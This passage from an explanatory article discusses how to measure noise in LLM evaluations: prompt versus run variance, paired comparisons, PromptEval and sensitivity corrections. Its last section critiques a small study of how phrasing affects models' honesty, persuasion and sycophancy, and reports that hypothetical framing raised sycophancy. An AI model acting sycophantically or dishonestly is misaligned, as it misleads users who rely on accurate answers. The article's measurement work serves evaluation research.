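The split also changes with the task. When three LLM judges classified 141 replies as safe or unsafe, their disagreements over particular replies made up 44% of the variance and prompt wording less than 5%. Money would therefore be better spent on more judges or replies than on more prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle under ten prompts, with 100 samples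 of each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and variation between repeats explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Some of these prompts gave the model a creative persona or an example to follow, so they changed more than the wording. Messing recommends measuring the split in a small pilot first.

### When repeats are worth the money

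Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models. If both answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference. The variation between runs doesn't cancel, because the two models vary independently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers and found that variation between runs was typically the larger part of the noise in such comparisons. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the tester treats them as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

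This doesn't contradict Messing's result on MMLU, which concerns the score of one model. Whether runs or questions vary more also depends on the sampling temperature. On one coding test, variation between runs was larger than variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

Repeats can also show how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task gives the exact score for all the planned runs, but the tester can't tell from single runs that the rest would agree. Their method uses 1,100 calls to run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the pairs rarely disagree, the tester can report a narrower confidence interval. In 15 of 16 tests on recorded results, the interval was narrower on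 average than with the same number of runs chosen at random. The median reduction across all 16 tests was 30.6%. The interval covers only the planned runs of those tasks, so it doesn't describe performance on new tasks.

Error bars based only on repeated runs can mislead readers who want to know how models will perform on new tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, publishes intervals that reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing recalculated them to include differences between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

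### Covering many prompts cheaply

A tester who wants scores for many prompts doesn't need to run every question with every prompt. PromptEval, a method introduced by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), runs a small, balanced selection and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it gives each prompt i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

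probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

The method pools answers across prompts to estimate each question's difficulty, and across questions to estimate each prompt's quality. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with only as many runs as two single-prompt evaluations, or 2% of the full set. From that distribution, a developer can read both the typical score and the score that a user with a poor prompt would get.

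PromptEval saves runs by assuming that a better prompt is better on every question. Its formula has no term for a prompt that fixes one question and breaks another, which is how answers flip while the average stays steady. It therefore works for measuring averages but can't find the questions that depend on wording. Its estimates can also be inaccurate when a developer is still tuning the prompts. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested that use and found average errors of at least 0.74 percentage points at every setting tried, compared with at most 0.21 for the paper's own method.

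### Separating wording from chance

Too few repeats can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. If a tester runs each wording R times and compares the averages, then

apparent variance between wordings ≈ true variance between wordings + r/R

A model that picks between two answers at random, whatever the wording, has an r of 0.25. With four runs per wording, chance alone gives the averages for each wording a variance of about 0.06, so they typically differ from 50% by 25 percentage points.

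Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, confirmed this with a control that treated copies of one prompt as different prompts. With two runs of each copy, the usual estimate of prompt sensitivity for a Qwen judge was 0.041, when the true value was zero. They corrected the estimate by measuring how often separate runs of the same prompt agree, much like the excess-disagreement calculation described earlier, and got −0.005.

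The correction can change which model appears more sensitive to wording. In one comparison, Qwen's uncorrected estimate was higher than Gemma 3's (0.025 against 0.019), but its corrected estimate was lower (0.005 against 0.018). When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, its repeats became far more consistent. The uncorrected estimate of prompt sensitivity stayed at 0.055, while the corrected estimate rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At low temperatures, a tester may learn little from repeats and should use more of the runs to test different wordings.

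### Tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

The same arithmetic applies to alignment evaluations, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In July 2026, a small team spent five days and about $80 testing whether the phrasing of such evaluations matters. They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each prompt had 26 variations, from typos to changes of tone and framing. The team ran every original prompt 20 times and every variation four times, but used only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy.

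The results were noisy, with no clear trend by type of variation or by the capability of the model. The design makes this unsurprising. For one model and one variation on the honesty test, four runs of each of two prompts make eight runs, to compare with 40 of the originals. If the model is honest half the time, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/8 + 0.25/40) ≈ 0.19

so only a change of about 38 points would stand out from chance. Many models scored near 0 or 1, where chance variation is smaller but a change in one direction has little room to appear. The lack of a trend is therefore weak evidence that phrasing doesn't matter.

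Averaging over the 14 models cuts the standard error to about 5 points, which makes the overall averages more informative. Presenting the request as hypothetical stood out because it consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though this pattern came largely from the weakest Llama models. But 26 variations on three tests make 78 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A hypothetical request may also deserve a different answer, in which case the change isn't a failure.

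The 20 repeats of each original are the most useful part of the design, because they show how much scores move when nothing changes. Almost all the models changed more between variations than between repeats on sycophancy, and most did on honesty and persuasion, though the pattern there was less clear. An average of four runs fluctuates more than an average of 20, so a fair comparison would set each variation's four runs against four randomly chosen repeats of the original.

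The main weakness is that each test uses only two or three scenarios, and more repeats wouldn't fix that. The honesty test used 248 runs per model. The same number would cover 124 base prompts, each run once in its original form and once as a hypothetical. For a model that is honest half the time, this would reduce the standard error of the average change from about 19 points to about 6, and the result would apply to far more than two scenarios. But the other 25 variations would go untested.
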